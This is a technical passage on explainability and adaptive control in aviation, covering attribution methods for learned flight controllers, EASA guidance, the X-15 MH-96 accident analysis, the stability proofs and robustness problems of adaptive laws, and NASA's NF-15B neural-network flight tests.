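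Random sampling tries only some of the orders in which the inputs can change. Halving its errors takes four times as many orders, which would use up the whole cycle. Kernel SHAP, the method Yue and colleagues used, samples sets of inputs and fits a weighted linear formula to the resulting commands.

DeepSHAP, which produced the Cessna attributions, works backwards through the network and compares each neuron's output with its output in the reference state. If the input to a tanh neuron has risen from 0 to 2, its output has risen from 0 to 0.96, so DeepSHAP assigns the input an influence of 0.48 per unit. A saliency map uses only the slope at the current point, which is 0.07 here, so it can show almost no influence for an input that has pushed a neuron close to its output limit. However, saliency maps are easy to produce and read. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic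 Controllers* (2026) presents the map as a bar chart, in which the bars for a no-fly zone's coordinates are the largest when the aircraft is near the zone.

The quickest option is to train a second network to predict the attributions. Beechey and Şimşek's version, FastSVERL, can continue training as the controller changes. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (2026) also uses such a network, because calculating SHAP values at every control step would have required a very large amount of computation. But the second network adds another learned component to the aircraft, with its own errors, and its explanations may lag behind if the controller learns in flight.

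An investigator can wait for explanations. The last ten seconds before an accident require 500 of them, and even the slowest method in the table would finish in under three hours on the quadrotor's processor. The investigator needs the recorded inputs and the exact weights. If the controller learns in service, this requires a record of how the weights changed during the flight.

### Controllers that people can read

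Another approach is to replace the network with something simpler. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree learns to copy a network that balances a pole. An auditor can follow the tree from test to test ("is the angle above 2 degrees?") to a command. A tree with at most six tests in a row has no more than 64 different commands, which would be about half a degree apart if spread evenly over the Citation's 35 degrees of elevator travel. Because the tree replaces smooth commands with jumps, the pole study measures how far the pole strays from upright and how often the force switches direction. On an aircraft, constant switching would also wear out the actuators.

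If the network flies the aircraft and the tree only explains it, the explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree. Letting the tree fly the aircraft makes the explanation exact but may worsen control. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), for example, the original learned policy achieved a 93% reduction in the costs of delivering more or less electricity than planned, while the readable policy achieved 82%. The readable policy still beat both a decision tree and the price rule that the industry often uses. A wind farm operator can decide to accept the 11-point difference, but in flight control, the loss could mean that the aircraft deviates further after a rudder jams.

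Designers can also restrict the controller from the start. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) distinguishes explaining a finished black box from building a policy whose inputs, structure and parameters have direct physical meaning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* keeps the network but splits its reward into parts, and tests this on a model of the Citation. Such an explanation could show, for example, that a controller allowed a larger pitch error to avoid an abrupt elevator movement. *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* also splits the reward, to find a dogfighting agent's strengths and weaknesses, but these findings mostly interest the agent's developers.

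### Correct labels with the wrong influence

Pilots think in manoeuvres rather than in degrees per input, so some researchers attach concepts to a controller's commands. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) simulated an aircraft following another in formation. Their explanations used four concepts: lead pursuit (aiming ahead of the other aircraft), lag pursuit (aiming behind it), climb and dive. Two of these apply at any moment.

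Rountree and colleagues first tested CW-Net, a design introduced in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024). CW-Net correctly identified the type of pursuit 91% of the time and climbing or diving 98% of the time. They then replaced the network's internal values for each concept with values from similar flight situations and measured how much the command changed. The two concepts that applied accounted for only 50% of the effect, the same share as if all four concepts had equal influence. A display could correctly show "lag pursuit, climb" while half of the influence on the command came from the values for lead pursuit and dive.

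Their own design removes the influence of absent concepts and trains the network on the results of such swaps. The applicable concepts then accounted for 94.5% of the effect, with almost the same control error. The result depends on correct training labels. When the researchers made 10% of the labels wrong, the share fell from 97% to 72% in their comparison, but the accuracy of the concepts hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop.

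This design also replaces the controller's final stage with a new one that imitates it, so the explanation is reliable only if the new stage flies the aircraft. Engineers would then have to verify that stage like any other controller.

Explanations can also be unstable. The two-unit network from the collision-avoidance example, *y* = max(0, *x*) − 2 max(0, *x* − 1), outputs 0.99 at both *x* = 0.99 and *x* = 1.01. But its slope changes from +1 to −1 between those points, so a saliency map would first show that raising *x* raises the output, then that it lowers it. The Shapley value relative to *x* = 0 is 0.99 at both points. Comparing over a larger distance is steadier here, but it again requires choosing a reference state. Averaging a flickering display over several cycles would make it readable but delay the explanation.

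### Attribution as an alarm

An automatic monitor can use attributions that a pilot would have no time to read. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) trained a simulated drone to fly an obstacle course using depth images. When they altered the images slightly, as an attacker might, the share of completed courses fell from 97% to 35%. They then trained two detectors to recognise the attacks from the drone's SHAP attributions. One used the attributions for each image and was 80% accurate. The other used the attributions of a hidden layer over ten time steps, was 91% accurate and ran fast enough for real-time use.

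The altered images looked almost normal, so this method may catch inputs that simple limits on brightness or contrast would miss. But 91% accuracy is too low for an alarm in regular service. If the detector wrongly flagged 9% of normal readings and took one reading a second, it would raise 324 false alarms an hour. Performance may also vary with the attack. Hickling and colleagues cite a similar detector for image classifiers that caught between 12.6% and 100% of attacks, depending on the data and the method.

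Attributions also change when the controller is working correctly. The no-fly zone should matter more as the aircraft approaches it, and airspeed should matter more near a stall. A monitor that compares every attribution with one average would flag both changes as faults, so its limits have to depend on the context, as they do in taxiing. Engineers also have to work out the limits again whenever they retrain the controller.

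### What EASA asks for

EASA separates operational explainability, which is for the people who use a system in service, from development and post-operations explainability, which is for engineers, authorities and investigators. How much operational explanation a system needs depends on how people and the system share the work. A system that only improves an existing display needs nothing beyond current rules for cockpit design. One that recommends a diversion airport has to help the pilot judge the recommendation. A fully autonomous system has no user on board who needs an explanation.

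When a system does need to explain its decisions, EASA wants a clear explanation that lets the user assess whether a decision is appropriate. The explanation might include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, the weight it gave to each factor, the circumstances it considered, any trade-off it made, and the sources of its data. Feature attribution supplies only some of this. For example, the Shapley value of an airspeed reading does not show which sensor produced the reading or whether that sensor was working.

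How detailed an explanation should be depends on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system. An experienced pilot may need less detail than a novice, and anyone with a high workload needs a short explanation. Users should be able to ask for more detail and, where a system allows it, adjust the level.

EASA recommends informing the crew before an action that affects how they fly, such as lowering the landing gear. In a time-critical situation, it sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation and suggests giving one afterwards. But it still wants users to receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them.

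EASA also requires each explanation to be valid, but it suggests no method for showing this, as it does for timing. The CW-Net result shows why a method is needed, since correct labels alone would not be enough. An applicant could use the rebuilt control law and the swapped concepts as tests.

These objectives fit some systems poorly. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applied EASA's guidance to a network that identifies which lights are connected to an aircraft computer. Many of the objectives did not apply because they centre on a human user. An inner-loop flight controller raises a similar difficulty even with a pilot on board, because nobody reviews 50 elevator commands a second. The pilot can, however, use an explanation of the controller's goal for the next half-minute.

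### A warning or a reason

The first argument against real-time explanations for pilots is that there may not be enough time to read them. In the taxiing example, the aircraft closest to the runway edge had only 1.8 seconds at 25 knots. At four words a second, a ten-word explanation takes 2.5 seconds to read. A warning to brake can be a single word or a sound, and the pilot can practise the response in advance.

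Engineers can validate a warning by counting its false alarms and missed detections. They would need a different test for each kind of explanation, and a second test of how pilots use it. A convincing but wrong explanation could be worse than none if it persuades a pilot to leave a faulty controller engaged.

Supporters of explanations can cite Kenny and colleagues, who put CW-Net in a real self-driving car and found that its explanations helped the driver predict the car's behaviour and adjust their own. A driver who can tell when the car is likely to fail is ready before any alarm sounds, and an alarm covers only the dangers its designers thought of.

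The same design failed the test of influence in the formation-flying simulation. The two results are compatible because they come from different vehicles and networks, and because a label can help people predict what a controller will do without causing the controller to do it. The label would become less reliable for prediction when its usual link to behaviour breaks down, most likely in an unfamiliar situation, where the driver or pilot needs the explanation most. The road experiment gives some support for explanations that build understanding over time, but it is weak evidence that showing reasons would help a pilot who has two seconds to act.

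Explanations are more useful when the pilot has time to read them. Suppose a learned system recommends diverting to another airport, and its explanation shows that it relied on an hour-old weather report. A pilot with ten minutes to decide can ask for a new report and may reject the advice. No alarm would have sounded, because the system was working as designed. For a command to the elevator or the nose wheel, a validated warning is better, and it can still name a cause, such as a blocked camera, if a separate check has confirmed it.

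Training can also teach pilots how a controller works before they fly, so that they can interpret its commands themselves. EASA calls this latent explainability. Engineers' attributions could inform this training, for example by showing that yaw rate has almost no effect on a controller's commands. That lesson stays true as long as the controller's weights don't change.

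## The X-15 accident of 1967 and the limits of self-adjusting control

The third X-15, a US rocket aircraft, had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, which changed its own settings according to what it measured during the flight. On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The MH-96 contributed to the loss, but so did an electrical fault, the cockpit display and several human decisions.

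### How the MH-96 set its gains

A B-52 released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, and the X-15's rocket could take it above 350,000 feet. The tail had almost no effect in the thin air at the top, but a small deflection lower down could turn the aircraft sharply. The MH-96 allowed for this by changing its gain, which is how many degrees it moved the tail for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. At a gain of 0.5, for example, it would move the tail 2 degrees for an error of 4 degrees per second.

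The controller measured the error against a reference model, a simple formula for how the aircraft should respond to the stick. In pitch, the model reached 63% of the commanded rate after half a second. A higher gain makes an aircraft follow the model more closely, up to a critical gain at which the controller over-corrects and the aircraft starts to oscillate.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 searched for the critical gain in flight by raising the gain until a small oscillation appeared, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the gain changer, which made these adjustments. A filter passed only signals near the frequency of the oscillation, and a circuit compared their strength with a fixed reference. The gain went down if the signals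 were too strong and up if they were too weak. The designers therefore needed neither airspeed measurements nor accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The weakness was that other things could change the strength of the filtered signal. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements contain some of the same frequencies, so they pushed the gain below its critical value. A large, slow command could instead drive the electronics to their limits and hide the oscillation, and the gain then kept rising while the oscillation grew.

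The tail surfaces made this more dangerous because they controlled both pitch and roll and could move at only 26 degrees per second. A 10-degree correction took 0.4 seconds. By then the aircraft could be rotating the other way, and the correction would add to the motion. If pitch control used all the available speed, none was left for roll. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

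Pilots still rated the MH-96 about as highly as the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s, and clearly higher outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. It had only two lasting failures in 65 flights. A fixed gain also did not completely prevent oscillation. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size, when the earlier fixed-gain system used a high gain at high dynamic pressure.

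### Less than five minutes

The timeline below comes from Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after launch (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 1:27 | He changes the mode of his main attitude display and the source of his flight data |
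| 1:33–1:53 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes past the specified bank angles, and the nose starts drifting right |
| 2:21 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:44 | The aircraft passes the top of its climb |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the thrusters with the left-hand stick |
| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45-degree dive |
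| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins a limit cycle, with the tail moving at its maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The X-15 reached a peak altitude of 266,000 feet, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*. By then its nose was about 15 degrees off the flight path. Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, still at Mach 4.7. The aircraft broke up under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways at around 65,000 feet, where the air is more than ten times as dense as at 118,000 feet.

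### What the controller contributed

The fault began outside the MH-96, in the experiment's motor. Nobody had tested the motor in flight-like conditions before installing it, because the rules did not require this for equipment that was not critical to flight. Barshi and colleagues treat that as an underlying cause. They conclude that the arcing set off the accident and that Adams had no reliable control while the arcing lasted.

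The MH-96 passed on part of the disturbance. Thompson and Welsh found that the noise repeatedly drove the gains below their critical values and slowed their recovery. The gain also determined when the thrusters came on automatically. The thrusters steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for the tail to do so. Adams was therefore trying to fly a precise manoeuvre with thrusters that worked intermittently, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that this distracted him from the yaw.

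The display then made the drift harder to notice and correct. One instrument had a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally, and there is evidence that after taking the left-hand stick, Adams responded to it as if it were the normal mode. He also had no reliable backup instrument at high altitude. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise find that the instrument and electrical failures affected his decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

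The original investigation gave more weight to vertigo. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it was the investigators' only explanation for why Adams did not notice the change of heading. Barshi and colleagues call this speculation, and find no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the planned manoeuvres. The controllers on the ground did not notice the drift either. Four seconds before Adams switched to the left-hand stick, they told him his heading was going in the right direction. The investigators later recommended a heading display for the control room.

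The MH-96 contributed most directly to the accident after the spin. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the tail became more effective and the critical gain dropped, but large signals had saturated the electronics, so the gain changer did not detect the oscillation. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he took the left-hand stick, but they think he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation, but he might still not have recovered from an inverted dive at Mach 4.7.

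The MH-96's monitors checked for failed components, but the oscillation could occur with every component working. A monitor on the system's outputs could have detected the tail swinging back and forth at full speed, leaving up to 17 seconds to act. Fixed-gain channels ran alongside the adaptive ones and were available as a fallback, which NASA considered satisfactory in an emergency. The X-62A's safety trips also rely on monitoring, but they check the aircraft against its limits instead of checking for failed components.

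### An adaptive law with a proof

The MH-96 lacked the mathematical proof of stability that later adaptive controllers have. A single equation is enough to show how the proof works. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024) also starts with first-order systems before moving to larger ones.

Let *x* be an aircraft's pitch rate in degrees per second, and *u* the effect of the control surface:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u$$

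The constant *a* is unknown. If it is positive, any rotation grows unless the controller stops it. The controller uses the pilot's command *r* and a gain *k*, and the reference model defines the desired pitch rate *m*:

$$u = r - kx, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -cm + r$$

Here *c* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With this controller, the aircraft follows *dx*/*dt* = −(*k* − *a*)*x* + *r*, which matches the model if *k* equals *a* + *c*. Call this ideal gain *k*\*. Nobody can calculate it because *a* is unknown, so the controller adjusts *k* from the error *e* = *x* − *m*:

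$$\frac{dk}{dt} = g\,e\,x$$

The constant *g* sets how fast the gain adapts. If the aircraft rotates in the positive direction faster than the model, *e* and *x* are both positive and the gain rises.

To prove that this works, subtract the model's equation from the aircraft's. The result is

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -ce - (k-k^*)x$$

The first term shrinks the error, while the second can increase it as long as the gain is wrong. The proof then combines both kinds of error in one quantity, called a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of stored energy:

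$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}$$

Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = e\left[-ce-(k-k^*)x\right] + (k-k^*)\,e\,x = -ce^2$$

This update is chosen so that the two terms containing the unknown *k*\* cancel. Since −*ce*² is never positive, *V* never rises, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. *V* also cannot fall below zero, so the total of *e*² over time is finite. If the command is bounded, *e* also cannot change arbitrarily fast, so it must approach zero.

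Suppose *a* = 1, *c* = 2 and *g* = 2, so the ideal gain is 3. The gain starts at zero, and a gust gives the aircraft a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second. There is no command, so the model's pitch rate stays at zero and the error equals the aircraft's pitch rate.

| Time (s) | Pitch rate *x* (°/s) | Gain *k* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.39 |
| 0.25 | 1.96 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
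| 0.5 | 1.22 | 3.46 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.97 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

The pitch rate rises at first because the gain is too low to stop it. After two seconds the pitch rate has fallen almost to zero, even though the controller was never given *a*.

### Following the model with the wrong gain

The gain in the table settles at 4 when it should be 3, because the update stops once the aircraft stops rotating and *x* is zero, whatever the gain is. If the gust had caused a pitch rate of only 0.1 degrees per second, the gain would have stopped at 2.01. A later command of *r* = 1 should produce a pitch rate of 0.5 degrees per second. Until the new error corrected the gain, the pitch rate would move toward 0.99 degrees per second with a gain of 2.01, or 0.33 with a gain of 4.

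To guarantee the right gain, the signal has to keep providing information, which is called persistent excitation. For this example, it means that there is some period *T* and some positive number *α* for which

$$\int_t^{t+T} x^2\,d\tau \ge \alpha$$

at every time *t*. A steady rotation is enough to identify one gain, but a controller with several gains needs signals that vary in several independent ways. Normal cruise flight doesn't provide them. An engineer could add small test movements of the control surfaces, at the cost of a rougher ride and extra wear.

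The proof also assumes that the control surface can always do what the controller commands. Suppose *u* cannot exceed 1.5 in either direction. After the 2-degree gust, even full control leaves *dx*/*dt* at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the rotation keeps growing and passes 5 degrees per second within two seconds. The gain keeps rising too, but a higher gain cannot push *u* past its limit.

### The Rohrs counterexample

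Real aircraft also have flexible structures, actuator lags and sensor delays that the designer's equations leave out. In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed how much damage small omissions of this kind could do. They applied a standard adaptive controller, designed for a first-order system, to this one:

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

In this notation, multiplying by *s* means taking a rate of change. The first fraction is the slow behaviour the designer modelled, and the second is a fast lag the designer left out. Feedback that opposes the output would be stable at any gain without the lag, but the lag makes the system unstable at gains above about 17. At 16.1 radians per second, or 2.6 cycles a second, the complete system delays a signal by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency pushes in the wrong direction.

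Rohrs and colleagues found two ways to cause the instability. One was a command with a strong component at 16.1 radians per second. The other was a constant command with a small disturbance at the same frequency in the measured output. In the second case, the error first settled near zero and the controller seemed to work, but its gains kept drifting until the system became unstable.

Their controller adjusted one gain on the command and another on the measured output. A constant command provides too little excitation to determine both gains, because many different pairs give the same steady output. The disturbance slowly moved the gains from one such pair to the next, towards values that were unstable because of the lag missing from the model.

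In the pitch example, sensor noise alone can make the gain drift. With no command, the model's output is zero and the update is *g* times the square of the measured pitch rate. That square is never negative, so noise can only raise the gain. Fast noise with an amplitude of 0.5 degrees per second would initially raise it by about 0.25 every second, even if the aircraft were flying perfectly.

Engineers can stop this with a dead zone, which switches off adaptation while the error is small. With a limit of 0.5 degrees per second, the noise alone would not change the gain. But the controller would also ignore a real rotation of 0.1 degrees per second. Starting from zero gain and without noise, this rotation would take 1.6 seconds to reach 0.5 degrees per second and trigger adaptation. The gain would stop increasing at 2, when the error fell back below the limit, and the remaining rotation would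 decay half as fast as the model requires.

Another remedy is to limit the gain itself. If the designer knows that gains above 17 are dangerous, a limit of 10 leaves a comfortable margin. But the controller can then no longer adapt to every kind of damage. If damage raised *a* to 12 in the pitch example, a gain of 10 would leave the aircraft unstable. The designer has to know in advance roughly how bad the damage could be, although unforeseen damage is one of the main reasons for using adaptive control. These difficulties remain when a neural network's weights take the place of *k*.

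### Flying the accident again in simulation

In the 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked what would have happened with a modern adaptive controller. They built a computer model of the X-15 from flight records, wind-tunnel measurements and theoretical calculations, reconstructed the MH-96, and replaced the pilot with an automatic controller. In a normal simulated flight, the altitude error was generally below 1% of the maximum altitude.

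Dydek and colleagues represented the electrical fault as a sudden loss of 80% of the right tail surface's effectiveness, 80 seconds into the flight. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun down. The gain also went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one never recovered from the spin, which they attribute to the absence of Adams's spin-recovery techniques from their model.

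They then replaced the MH-96 with a fixed controller tuned for ten points along the planned path, plus an adaptive part. The adaptive part's update is a larger version of *g·e·x*, with a limit on the size of the adjusted parameters. It also estimates how much of the error comes from control surfaces reaching their limits and adapts only to the rest, so saturation does not keep driving up the gains. With the same failure, this controller completed the flight almost as accurately as without it, even though the surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits and the damaged one had the equivalent of only 6 degrees of travel in each direction instead of 30.

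From this, Dydek and colleagues conclude that with modern controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe. The simulation cannot support so broad a claim. The real fault was electrical noise that disturbed the gains, the instruments and the thrusters for nearly three minutes and then stopped, whereas the simulation modeled an 80% loss of one tail surface. That it produced the same symptoms shows only that a tail failure could have caused them.

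The modern controller also had better information than anyone had on the real flight. Unlike the MH-96, it uses the angle of attack and the sideslip angle, and the simulation assumes perfect sensors. NASA describes the readings of both angles as unreliable at high altitude, and on the day of the accident Adams changed the source of this data while the malfunction lights were on. An adaptive controller given a wrong sideslip reading would adapt to an error that didn't exist.

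The simulated tail has a limit on its deflection, but Dydek and colleagues list none on its speed, and during the real oscillation the tail was moving at its maximum speed. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) presented an adaptive controller with a stability guarantee under a strict speed limit. Earlier work by the same researchers had allowed commands to exceed the limit. The proof behind the 2008 controller, in Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, also requires commands to change slowly enough to guarantee that the errors stay bounded. That assumption is reasonable for a planned climb but much less so for a pilot recovering from a spin.

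It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from adaptation. The new controller had more measurements, accounted for the way pitch, roll and yaw affect each other, and had a better fixed part. Dydek and colleagues credit all three for its success, but they did not test the fixed part alone with the same failure. Their later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), describes the new design as combining scheduled gains, adaptation and allowance for saturation.

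The reanalysis is good evidence that a modern adaptive controller can handle a sudden tail failure that the MH-96 cannot handle in simulation. Barshi and colleagues give a more direct reason to think the accident was avoidable. They judge that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the ground controllers had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction, which appeared in the telemetry one minute after launch and nearly three minutes before the spin.

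## NASA's F-15 tests of neural networks that learned in flight

Nearly four decades after the X-15 accident, NASA let neural networks adjust the controls of an F-15 fighter in flight. The Intelligent Flight Control System programme aimed to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or a jammed control surface. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots who have landed badly damaged aircraft were usually very skilled and very lucky. They hoped adaptive control would reduce the need for such skill and luck.

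The test aircraft was the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small moving surfaces ahead of the wing. Its stabilators, the two all-moving halves of the tailplane, controlled pitch and helped control roll. No mechanical linkage connected the stick to the surfaces, so engineers could safely simulate a failure by having the software hold a working surface still.

### Finding an error in the aircraft model

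The first-generation system combined a frozen network with one that learned. The frozen network stored aerodynamic data as derivatives, numbers that describe how strongly each motion or surface movement acts on the aircraft at a given speed, attitude and set of surface positions. The controller used these derivatives to calculate its gains. A separate program estimated the same derivatives from the aircraft's motion, and the learning network stored the differences between the estimates and the frozen network's values for use when similar conditions returned.

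*Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes a test of this idea that arose from a mistake. Engineers had trained the frozen network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. They discovered the mistake only after flights in 1999, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. When the programme resumed in 2001, they left the mistake in place to see whether the learning part would detect it.

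In the summer 2003 flights, a 15-second automatic manoeuvre moved the control surfaces at independent frequencies, which gave the estimator the persistent excitation it needed. The estimator changed an important derivative, the pitching effect of angle of attack, by more than 50%. Two manoeuvres gave almost the same correction for this derivative (0.0025 and 0.0024), but their corrections for the vertical force due to angle of attack differed widely (0.0017 and 0.0030). Ordinary flying was less informative because a pilot's inputs move several surfaces together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The team therefore cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13.

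The aircraft recorded the learning network's output but did not send it to the controller. When Williams-Hayes added the network's corrections to a simulator, the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best of three levels. The flights therefore showed that the system could find a modelling error on a healthy aircraft, but they did not show how the aircraft would fly if the controller used the corrections as the network learned them.

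### Twenty-three adjustable weights

In the second generation, first flown in early 2006, the network's output reached the controls. The system compared the aircraft's response with a reference model, as the X-15's controller did, and the network adjusted the commands to reduce the error. The system did not estimate derivatives, and the network made its adjustments "without regard to knowing the cause of the error", according to *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*.

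There were three networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, and they were very simple. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe each as a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$U_{ad} = \sum_i W_i B_i$$

Here *U*<sub>ad</sub> is the correction, the *B*ᵢ are the inputs and the *W*ᵢ are the weights. The pitch network had seven inputs: the pitch, roll and yaw commands, the pitch error, the accumulated pitch error, the angle of attack and a constant. The roll network had six and the yaw network ten, for a total of 23 weights. Changing a weight has the same effect as changing a gain in an ordinary controller. The engineers could therefore freeze the weights after a flight and analyse the result with standard methods, which would be much harder for a network with thousands of weights and several layers.

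The networks updated their weights 80 times a second by the rule

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -G\left(U_{err}\,B + L\,|U_{err}|\,W\right)$$

where *U*<sub>err</sub> is the error signal and *G* sets the speed of learning. The first term is the basic adaptive law from the X-15 example with the opposite sign convention. The second pulls the weight back towards zero, and *L* sets how strongly. If the error stays positive and the input stays at 1, the weight stops changing at −1/*L*, so with *L* = 2 it cannot go beyond −0.5.

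A stability proof for this kind of controller guarantees that the errors and weights stay bounded, but a bounded error can still be large enough to break an aircraft. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that such proofs do not give the size of the bounds or the time needed to reach them.

The team therefore added dead zones and put fixed limits on the weights. Engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator without any failure, then set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw.

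### A stuck stabilator

For the first failure, the software locked the left stabilator at its trim position (the position for steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. This halved the aircraft's pitching power, and because only the right stabilator could move, moving the stick forwards or backwards produced more roll than pitch. In the 4-degree case, the right stabilator had to move another 3 degrees, and each aileron more than 5.5 degrees, to hold the aircraft steady.

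Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Without a failure, both gave a 2 for holding position precisely. The table shows their ratings for the same task with the stabilator locked.

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
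| Trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The team's assigned goal was to improve handling by one level, but most ratings without learning were already in Level 1, so there was little room for improvement. Pilot A's first rating was much worse than the second because the pilots were learning too. Without realising it, they had begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, which also changed the data the network was learning from.

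Learning helped in pitch. Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish in the 2-degree case, and the measurements also showed an improvement, with about 30% less unwanted roll near the frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly. But in two of Pilot B's tests, learning led to a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem mainly to one weight, which fed the roll command into the pitch correction. The weight reduced the pitching that occurred when the pilot rolled the aircraft, but it also distorted the roll response. In a computer model, changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 restored normal roll without any obvious drawback. The network had not made this change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. A smaller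 dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to errors it should ignore.

### An unstable aircraft

The second failure made the aircraft less stable. The canards normally move with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft balanced. Engineers multiplied this movement by a negative number, so the canards pushed the nose the wrong way. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports measurements of how close the aircraft then came to instability. The table converts these measurements into how far the controller's overall gain could fall, and how much extra delay it could tolerate, before the aircraft became unstable.

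| Canard multiplier | Gain loss tolerated, learning off | Gain loss tolerated, learning on | Delay tolerated, learning off | Delay tolerated, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 0.12 s | not flown |

Learning clearly made the aircraft safer on both measures when the multiplier was −1.5. With the two mildest failures, it slightly reduced the tolerable delay because the network had raised the gain and made the loop faster.

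The weights also failed to settle after the larger failures. At −1.5, a pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but it began to resonate at about 15 radians per second, or 2.4 cycles per second. Bosworth warns that a further rise in gain could eventually excite vibrations in the structure. The learning rule responds to error but does not measure the stability margin, so it would react to a shrinking margin only once oscillations began.

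### How the engineers limited the network

The learning software ran on a single research computer without a duplicate. The conventional control laws ran on the aircraft's four-channel flight control system, which could take over at any time. This is run-time assurance, as on the X-62A. The pilots could also disengage the network themselves in three ways.

Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, explain how the automatic protection developed. The flight control computers checked the aircraft's state against an envelope, which the pilot could set to one of two sizes. These are some of the limits:

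| Quantity | Smaller envelope | Larger envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Bank angle | ±90° | ±180° |
| Roll rate | ±75°/s | ±300°/s |
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
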